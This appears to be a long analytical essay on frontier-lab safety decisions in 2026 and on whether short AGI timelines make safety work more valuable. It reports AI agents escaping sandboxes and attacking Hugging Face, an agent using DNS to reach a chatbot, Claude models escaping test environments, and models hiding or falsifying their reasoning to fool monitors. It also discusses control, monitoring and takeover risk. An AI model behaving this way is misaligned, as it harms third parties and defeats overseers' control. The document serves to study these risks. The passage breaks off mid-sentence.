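In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents hacked out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on July 20 and immediately stopped running its frontier models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could restart.

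On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

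The cause of the pause is not entirely clear. In its statement, OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, while Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the start of the two-week pause to late July. If Kahn's date is right, the pause began before OpenAI had reached that conclusion, and the attack is the more likely cause. OpenAI has reason to prefer the other explanation, because it would mean that its policy worked as designed.

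Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI would slow the model's development and expand its testing before any release, as the framework required. Many jobs involving Astra stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, a rare documented case of a lab giving safety research priority.

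OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the jobs it thought riskiest and had not covered other training and test runs with tools. From August it monitored all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, and all use of Astra with tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to stop the job if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

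None of this kept Astra off the market for long. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. By September 11 the model was on sale. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use had left OpenAI short of compute, so it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Within about five weeks of the first warning, a chip shortage had replaced safety review as the limit on customers' access.

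The second pause followed on September 20. An agent that was supposed to be offline had been asked to find some information. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it used a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Nobody was harmed, but the August measures should have prevented this, and OpenAI conceded that the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions.

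The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it had validated a fix and tested its defences again by attacking them. It abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

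The Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published by KSL, reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the escape. OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training and begun searching its own infrastructure for vulnerabilities. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had considered its own checks sufficient to restart training, but they had missed problems that outsiders could find.

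More durable changes came afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that directly fixes September's failure by halting a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described how OpenAI brought in four outside groups, including METR, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

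The two pauses add up to about 25 days. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), so even if the pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have delayed it by less than a quarter of one doubling. They did not stop all of it, although the hold on the largest run lasted longer. OpenAI took the time from capability research, and customers lost little. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the public interface for developers ran as usual during the second pause.

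In the one clear case where safety conflicted with a release date, OpenAI said on September 28 that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a selling point in an agent, but it also led the agent in the September 20 incident to keep looking for a way out after its first attempts failed. The company's annual developer conference was the next day, which made it awkward to have no new model. It was also the eve of a White House meeting about AI, when showing caution was more useful than usual. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about seven weeks after it announced the delay.

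### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic did not pause as OpenAI did in August. It said its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a bold claim, because between July and August Anthropic had itself reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models got out of the test environment and reached real systems. It blamed wrongly configured network isolation at an outside testing partner.

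Anthropic may have done more than it publicized. 北京商报 also reports, without giving a source, that after these incidents the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused training it considered non-essential. If the report is true, moving engineers from product work to those teams is the closest recorded example of what people ask for when they want more attention to safety relative to product competition.

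In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists choices that he says cost Anthropic money in the past year. One was delaying Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 but withheld from the general public. Others include using bioweapons filters strict enough to annoy legitimate users and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

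Anthropic restricted Mythos, a powerful hacking tool, to companies that defend networks. This is sensible on safety grounds, but such a restriction also lets a company ration scarce chips and build relations with its biggest customers. Outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic would have waited without those other benefits, and it has not published the release date it would otherwise have chosen.

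In November an Anthropic spokesperson added that the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to improve security. A pre-training delay is more interesting than a release delay because it could affect how soon AGI arrives, not just what customers can buy. The company did not say how long the delay lasted.

### The dissent of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic in September and said the rush to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, the charge was that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible lab and was therefore racing to build it first. Nobody responsible for the subject at Anthropic seems to have denied the danger. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter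 reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. That month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson's departure is more informative than most because the person who assembles a safety report sees which tests the company ran, which it skipped and how the launch date affected the wording.

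On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. It is hard to know whether this would help. Leaving frees people to speak, and a lab that cannot hire safety researchers may have to change its practices. But the people who leave are the most likely to have objected to the next rushed launch. People who resign also do not always leave the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI.

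The Center for AI Safety then organised a public statement, released on November 18, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the pause commitment Anthropic had dropped in February. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. Amodei had already answered much the same charge in his reply to Calvin, arguing that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier than from behind it. The signatories and Amodei agree on most of the facts, including the racing, but disagree about whether being in front gives a company enough influence over others to justify racing.

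The broadest report of unease inside the labs appeared on November 24. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the systems that monitor them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety.

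OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. Anthropic is plainly right about internal models. The July attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both involved models under test, and neither required a release. Withholding a model from every customer would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about loss of control if the lab still used the model for research. The lab might even get further ahead of the public's knowledge of what AI can do. We can therefore learn less about a company's caution from a delayed release than we could in 2024, and more from its decisions about what to train and how to run it internally.

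### Going public

Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared during 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the resulting pressure on the companies to keep producing better models to justify the valuations they sought, which were in the trillions of dollars. Goldman Sachs expects businesses to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The labs must earn a profit on their part of that spending while keeping customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. A private company could explain a pause to a few patient backers, but stock market investors may react to one as they would to missed quarterly earnings.

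Even before the listings, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Shareholders also have reasons to want safety, because courts can make a company pay for harm its products cause, and an AI that hacks a government website would hurt the company's share price.

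A listing also requires a company to disclose information, and Anthropic's filings included details of its compute spending and the pace of its research. Nobody has yet documented a case of Anthropic or OpenAI bringing a release forward for the sake of a listing, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while preparing for one. Still, a listing does put pressure on a company to release sooner, and that pressure would be much stronger after a first bad quarter as a public company than it has been so far.

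### How far to trust the record

Employees who are content with how their company handles safety rarely resign over it or call a reporter. More than two dozen anonymous sources is a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff at two companies that employ thousands, so their accounts are little evidence of what the median employee thinks. Leaks also don't reveal the disputes that a safety team won quietly. A new employer, a campaign or concern for their reputation may also influence what former employees say.

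The companies' accounts, by contrast, tend to favor the companies. OpenAI chose when to announce its pauses and called them "pacing", which sounds better than saying that its agents had attacked another company. A company can announce every delay it accepts without disclosing the tests it shortened. We also hear almost nothing about release decisions at Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX, which is not evidence of good conduct.

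The most reliable evidence is what people said against their own interest. OpenAI disclosed that its automatic shutdown had failed, Altman agreed in 2024 that Leike had a point, and Anthropic said it would no longer promise to stop alone. These admissions fit the critics' account better than the companies' usual claim that safety always comes first. But the cancelled training run and the delayed model are also hard to dismiss as public relations, because OpenAI gave up work it had paid for.

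On this evidence, both companies will accept delays of days or weeks once something has visibly gone wrong, and OpenAI at least has made lasting repairs afterwards. Neither is known to have accepted a delay long enough to risk its place among the leaders. No company in these cases stopped because of a forecast that AGI was close. OpenAI stopped because of what its models had just done or would soon be able to do, so its safety work in those weeks came after the failures it might have prevented.

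## Does having less time make safety work more valuable?

OpenAI was able to repair its systems after its agents escaped because the damage was small. Nobody could make repairs after an AI takeover, so people have to do the safety work beforehand. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) draws the usual conclusion that if AGI will arrive within several years, people who care about humanity's future have only those years to influence it and should work very hard on safety now.

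If AGI is only a few years away, safety work is more urgent, but each hour of it isn't necessarily worth more. Work that can produce results in time becomes more valuable, while there is little reason to start projects that would finish too late.

### Why a near date might raise the value

Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding people does not speed it up. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates this with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it is 24 years away, the work will not be finished in time, even if the field has doubled in size.

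Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that research is limited by either the supply of people and chips or the ways to divide work among them, whichever is scarcer. Engineers improving a robot factory, for example, usually have to test one change before they know which to try next.

This is a good reason to start early, but it is weaker support for the claim that a very near date makes safety research more valuable. Two years is too short to finish even Soares's five-year pieces. If time is the main constraint, a lab gains more by slowing its capability research than by moving product engineers into safety.

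If AGI arrives soon, it will also arrive before many people have worked on safety. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline. This total is smaller if AGI comes early, because only people already in the field or about to join it can contribute, so each extra researcher-year adds more.

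Cotton-Barratt compares the two dates with a ratio:

value of work on early AGI ÷ value of work on late AGI = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared the value of an extra researcher working on early AGI, arriving within twenty years, with one working on late AGI, arriving in the five decades after that. Their median guesses were that early AGI was 0.22 times as likely as late AGI, that today's work would prove 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AGI would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these guesses an extra researcher was worth over three times as much on early AGI, even though it was less likely.

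Takeover is probably more likely when AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, accepts this but disputes what people conclude from it. Short timelines tend to go with fast takeoffs, because whatever makes AI easier to improve brings AGI closer and also speeds up later progress. The most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, which works badly if the stronger models pull far ahead within weeks. Governments would also have less warning.

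Taylor and MacAskill see one substantial counterargument. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values and may make them easier to train safely than whatever replaces them. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be developed from these models.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and 75 percent if there is almost no dedicated effort. The two cases also differ in political will, so more time alone would reduce the risk by less than the gap between these estimates.

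But a higher risk is not always easier to reduce. Suppose the chance of success, s, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as preparation improves. The gain from a little more preparation is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is greatest when the odds are even. By that formula, extra preparation removes almost three times as much risk at Greenblatt's 75 percent takeover risk as at his 7 percent, but at 99 percent it would remove less than at either.

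Oscar Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that pessimists and optimists can draw opposite lessons from the same forecast. People who think AI takeover is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come if AGI arrives unusually early, and prepare for that. Those who think takeover is nearly certain if AGI comes soon may do better to prepare for later dates, when they would have a chance of preventing it.

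### Early work that multiplies

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, examines when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

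Ord weighed this against several reasons to act early. One is course setting, since a movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out in its second year than in its twentieth. Another is self-improvement, since a person who acquires a skill early has longer to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. Growth can matter most. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. He was least sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage before starting the next. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

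Ord guessed that direct research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction could have ten times as much. He recommended concentrating on growth and direction for a decade and leaving most direct research until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the field enough academic standing to attract people.

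This advice relied on expert surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If each recruit leads to others and the field grows 20 percent a year, an hour of recruiting yields about 95 hours of work after 25 years, close to Ord's figure of a hundred, but only 1.4 hours after two years. At 40 percent a year, the field's recent rate, it yields about two hours after two years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because people can now see which companies and what kind of model are likely to matter. Ord's reasoning therefore favours direct research if AGI is two years away.

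The introduction to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Rob Wiblin, says Ord thinks AI will probably not transform the world for another decade. At 20 percent growth a year, an hour spent recruiting now would become about six hours of work in ten years, so field-building would still be a good investment.

Cotton-Barratt tried a second model, in which all work on a problem attracts further work in proportion to it. The calculation then uses the amount of work people have already done on each problem instead of the total still to come. Using his colleagues' median guesses, he found that work on late AGI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AGI. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

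### Probability times leverage

Taylor and MacAskill separate two things that arguments about timelines often run together. The value of preparing for a date is

probability of the date × leverage

where leverage is the good that the effort does if the date turns out to be right. Their note sets probability aside and compares only leverage, in two forms:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

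trajectory impact = chance of avoiding a takeover × improvement in the future without one

Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the survivors then live under a permanent dictatorship, and work to prevent that dictatorship is wasted if AI takes over first. The common argument that short timelines make safety work more valuable considers only the reduction in takeover risk. It leaves out the other half of the first formula, which is how good the future would be without a takeover.

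The note compares worlds in which AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs reaches that point first, and most of the world looks as it did in early 2026. Few industries outside software rely heavily on AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. Takeoff is fast because better software alone can drive it. Safety organisations have plenty of money, partly from investments in AI companies, but can't spend most of it in time.

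By 2035, China may be ahead, particularly if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's labs, perhaps after a period of disappointing progress. Governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI of roughly the 2026 level and will have lived with its propaganda and biological risks. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. A takeoff then would be slower still, so people may have a long period to use human-level AI for safety work. Safety advocates will have had twenty more years to learn but will probably have less influence, especially if the leading project is in China.

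### Guessing what each future would be worth

To compare takeover impact across these worlds, Taylor and MacAskill needed to know how good the future would be if AI did not take over. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and each estimated how likely civilisation is to meet four conditions for reaching such a future. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the copy of their note on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the value of the future after a takeover at 0 and that of the best achievable future at 1. Each percentage in the table assumes that civilisation has met the conditions above it.

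| Condition | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
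| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than twenty people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor's 76 percent for 2027 is the chance of avoiding this, after subtracting two risks that total 24 percent. Taylor gives China a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and about half of those cases end in extreme concentration, which makes 5 percent. The United States has an 85 percent chance of gaining that advantage, with a 22 percent risk of a coup if it does, which adds 19 percent. For 2035, Taylor lowers the American coup risk to 10 percent but raises China's chance of dominance to 30 percent.

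Taylor estimates that a 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as a 2027 one (0.27 divided by 0.21). MacAskill's figures give 1.54. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill). If they think 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the required cut halves to about 0.65 or 0.77 points.

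The note names power concentration as the main thing that lowers the value of an early future. In both authors' estimates, however, extreme concentration accounts for less than a fifth of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gap comes from the last two conditions, values and reflection, though milder concentration of power also affects the estimates for values. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of the one for reflection. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. With the correct product, a 2035 future would be worth about 1.75 times a 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times.

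Taylor and MacAskill published the note as rough work and don't ask readers to rely on its numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. They began by expecting longer timelines to mean better futures, but became less sure as they thought about China. They stand by the concept that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what comes afterwards, and that concept holds up well. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 based on such guesses is too small to decide much, particularly when the values the two authors gave the same 2027 future differ by a factor of nearly five.

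### Who should prepare for which date

The note gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably prepare for the earlier dates. When time is short, skilled people are scarcer than money, and those already in place can plausibly cut risk by the extra 30 to 50 percent that the comparison requires.

For funders, the note favours dates nearer 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years because setting up organisations and training researchers takes time. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of AIs to do research, with no recruiting and no limit on how many they use.

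A funder planning for AGI in 2035 can still spend quickly today. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers and invests the rest. If AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and was hard to make safe, the best plan was to spend about 35 percent of the funder's capital each year in the 2020s. In an intermediate case it was about 12 percent, while real funders at the time were spending 3 percent at most. Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some of the model's roughly forty adjustable inputs. Still, the case for spending faster is plausible, and waiting also has risks. More than half of the wealth that Cook counted as available for good causes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication.

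People working to make a future without AI takeover go better should, tentatively, prepare for AGI to arrive even later, around 2045. Their work matters only if humanity keeps control, which is more likely if AGI takes longer to arrive. Taylor and MacAskill couldn't tell whether these people would achieve more or less by then, because they would have more knowledge and resources but less influence over whoever was building AGI.

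Delaney reviewed much the same considerations and slightly favored planning for early dates. He suggests preparing for AGI to arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will have arrived. One of his reasons is that people who prepare for early AGI can change their plans if it doesn't arrive, while people who prepare for late AGI may discover their mistake too late to adjust.

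### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group of funders and labs can pay for 4,000 researcher-years of safety work and must divide it between preparing for AGI in 2028, which they think has a 20 percent chance, and AGI in 2036, which has the other 80 percent. Other people will do 2,000 researcher-years of work for the early date and 20,000 for the late one. Work for one date doesn't help with the other. As in Cotton-Barratt's first model, success rises with the logarithm of the total work done for each date, and preparing for either date is equally hard.

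If the group gives x researcher-years to the early date, the best split is the one at which one more researcher-year would do equal good on either side:

0.2 / (2,000 + x) = 0.8 / (20,000 + 4,000 − x)

The solution is x = 3,200. The group should put 80 percent of its effort into the date with a 20 percent chance, because so few other people will have prepared for it. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

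| Change to the invented numbers | Share of effort for the early date |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A late future is worth 1.29 times an early one (Taylor) | 56% |
| A late future is worth 1.54 times an early one (MacAskill) | 41% |
| Others do 8,000 researcher-years for the late date, not 20,000 | 20% |
| Each researcher-year for the late date goes into recruiting and yields five | 0% |

The answer depends most on what other people will do and how well early effort multiplies. If others do only 8,000 researcher-years for the late date, they have already divided their work in proportion to the probabilities, and the group should do the same, putting most of its work into the late date. If recruiting works as well as in the last row, it beats direct research on the early date altogether. One of the two Forethought estimates is above half and the other is below, so a reader who accepted all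 the other assumptions would still have to choose between Taylor's guesses and MacAskill's.

Some safety work would help whether AGI arrives early or late, which strengthens the case for preparing for the earlier date. For example, a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers would be useful in 2028 and probably still useful in 2036.

### What can people finish in two years?

The second of the two executives who accepted Shane Legg's forecast thought that research begun now would not be finished in thirteen months. This is the obvious objection to hurrying, but the example leaves it out because its logarithm gives every bit of work some benefit. Suppose instead that work for the early date has no effect until it totals 10,000 researcher-years. The group's 4,000 and everyone else's 2,000 would then achieve nothing, so the group should put all its effort into work aimed at 2036.

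Whether having less time makes safety work more valuable depends on the work. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* for an imaginary lab that expects AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay it by more than three months. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs. He thought the lab must, at a minimum, stop anyone from stealing its models and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals.

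Much of what he proposed is engineering that a lab could do in months:

- Monitoring what models write in their reasoning and what they do, partly with simple detectors that cost almost nothing to run.
- Keeping that written reasoning readable and honest, even if ordinary uses then cost twice as much.
- Control, which means designing the work so that a model can't do serious harm even if it is scheming.
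- Tests for dangerous abilities and for scheming, including a search through 100 million real responses for signs of it.
- Physical and computer security.

OpenAI replaced its failed automatic shutdown within about two months, which shows that a lab can do some of this quickly. Some work outside the labs is also fast. Delaney thinks internal policy at AI developers can matter on very short timelines, and *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* recommends demonstrating dangerous capabilities to decision-makers, work it describes as underfunded.

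Other work has little chance of paying off by 2028. Forethought's examples are outreach to school and university students, support for junior politicians who may later hold senior office, and building a strong community of safety researchers in China. The same is true of work like Soares's 25-year pieces, such as a basic theory of how to give a mind far more capable than ours the goals we intend. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that such a project might still be useful unfinished if AIs that do research can take it over.

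The objection therefore rules out some kinds of safety work but not others, and those that remain are mostly ways of catching a dangerous model rather than building a safe one. Hobbhahn thought his list was far from sufficient, and it is meant for someone who has two or three years. When Taylor and MacAskill published their note, the end of 2027 was nearly two years away. It is now about thirteen months away. A researcher who needed six months of training could have worked for three quarters of the time remaining then, but only about half of the time remaining now.

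Using their model, Cook and Corlouer found that it only occasionally makes sense to give up on an early AGI date that one thinks likely and bet on a later one. The chance of success must be low now but able to rise steeply after a few more decades of preparation, other disasters must be unlikely in the meantime, and influence over AI developers must either stay affordable or not matter much. Influence is already getting more expensive as other groups compete for it, so the bet looks poor for most funders. However, the model largely leaves out research by anyone else, which Cook and Corlouer call its biggest weakness.

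### From safety budgets to products

These comparisons all weigh one use of safety resources against another. A funder can use them to choose between backing monitoring and recruitment, but they don't help an executive decide whether to take fifty engineers off a product. Forethought's note contains no estimate of what customers would lose or what the lab would do with the money they pay.

Ratios were enough for the note, but to make that decision the executive needs to know the absolute reduction in takeover risk. Fifty engineers might lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point or by nothing measurable, and a 1.5-fold difference between dates doesn't show which. The executive then has to weigh that reduction against the product's benefits in a common unit, which means deciding how much a small cut in the risk of losing everything is worth.

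Moving product engineers to safety work also helps only if they can do it. The argument from short timelines is strongest for people who already know the field, and most product engineers don't. Many could still build monitoring or security systems without much retraining, as the 150 whom Anthropic reportedly moved may have done. Companies can move chips to safety work without retraining anyone, but the chips are of little use unless researchers have experiments to run on them.

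Taking staff or chips from capability research may also change when AGI arrives. The note treats each date as given, and Cook and Corlouer's funder cannot delay AGI either. A lab might be able to delay it, at least for its own models, and would then gain time as well as safety work. In Soares's toy model, only a delay helps once fewer years remain than the longest piece of research requires.

Finally, a near date may also raise the value of competing. If today's leading labs will build AGI, a cautious company among them has more influence over how that goes than it would if AGI were built in 2035 by a company that does not exist yet. Forethought makes a similar point about investors, arguing that a stake in a current front-runner is most valuable if timelines are short. A near date is therefore a reason to move engineers to safety only if it adds more to the value of their safety work than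 to the value of the lead they were helping to keep.

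## Can safety research be left until AI systems can do it?

An executive deciding whether to take fifty engineers off a product could instead leave most of the safety research to future AI systems. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, who do 200 researcher-years of work in two years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, the same team could do those 200 researcher-years of work in about a week. Human safety work today would then be a tiny part of the eventual total, and the lab might do better to reach that future first and use its AI systems for safety research afterwards.

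Many people in the field accept part of this argument, that AI systems could do safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But it did not conclude that safety research could wait. It said that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, was not necessarily worth pursuing for these benefits, and that it could not assume safety research would keep pace. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

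The one-week figure is too optimistic because, as Cotra's calculation showed, progress speeds up much less than labour does. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood interprets it, was about forty times. If safety research followed the same pattern up to a hundredfold speedup in labour, the two years of work would take a little over three months on Redwood's guess and about ten months on Anthropic's estimate. Either would still save a lot of time, so the argument still holds, but the lab would need months in which to use its AI labour.

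### What AI can do in research now

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing an estimated 23 percent to 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

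People still supply most of the judgement. In OpenAI's earlier data, from the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models came out about two months apart, so the human lead in ideas may not last.

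Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development uses a different measure. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家 explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, although a constant bias would not explain why the share Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February.

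Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to hand over, so comparing them does not show which lab has automated more. Neither figure separates safety research from other work.

### Two trials of automated alignment research

Anthropic has tested more directly whether AI can do alignment research. In the first trial, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, the problem was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to oversee AI smarter than themselves. The weak "teacher" shows the strong "student" what it considers good answers, and the score is

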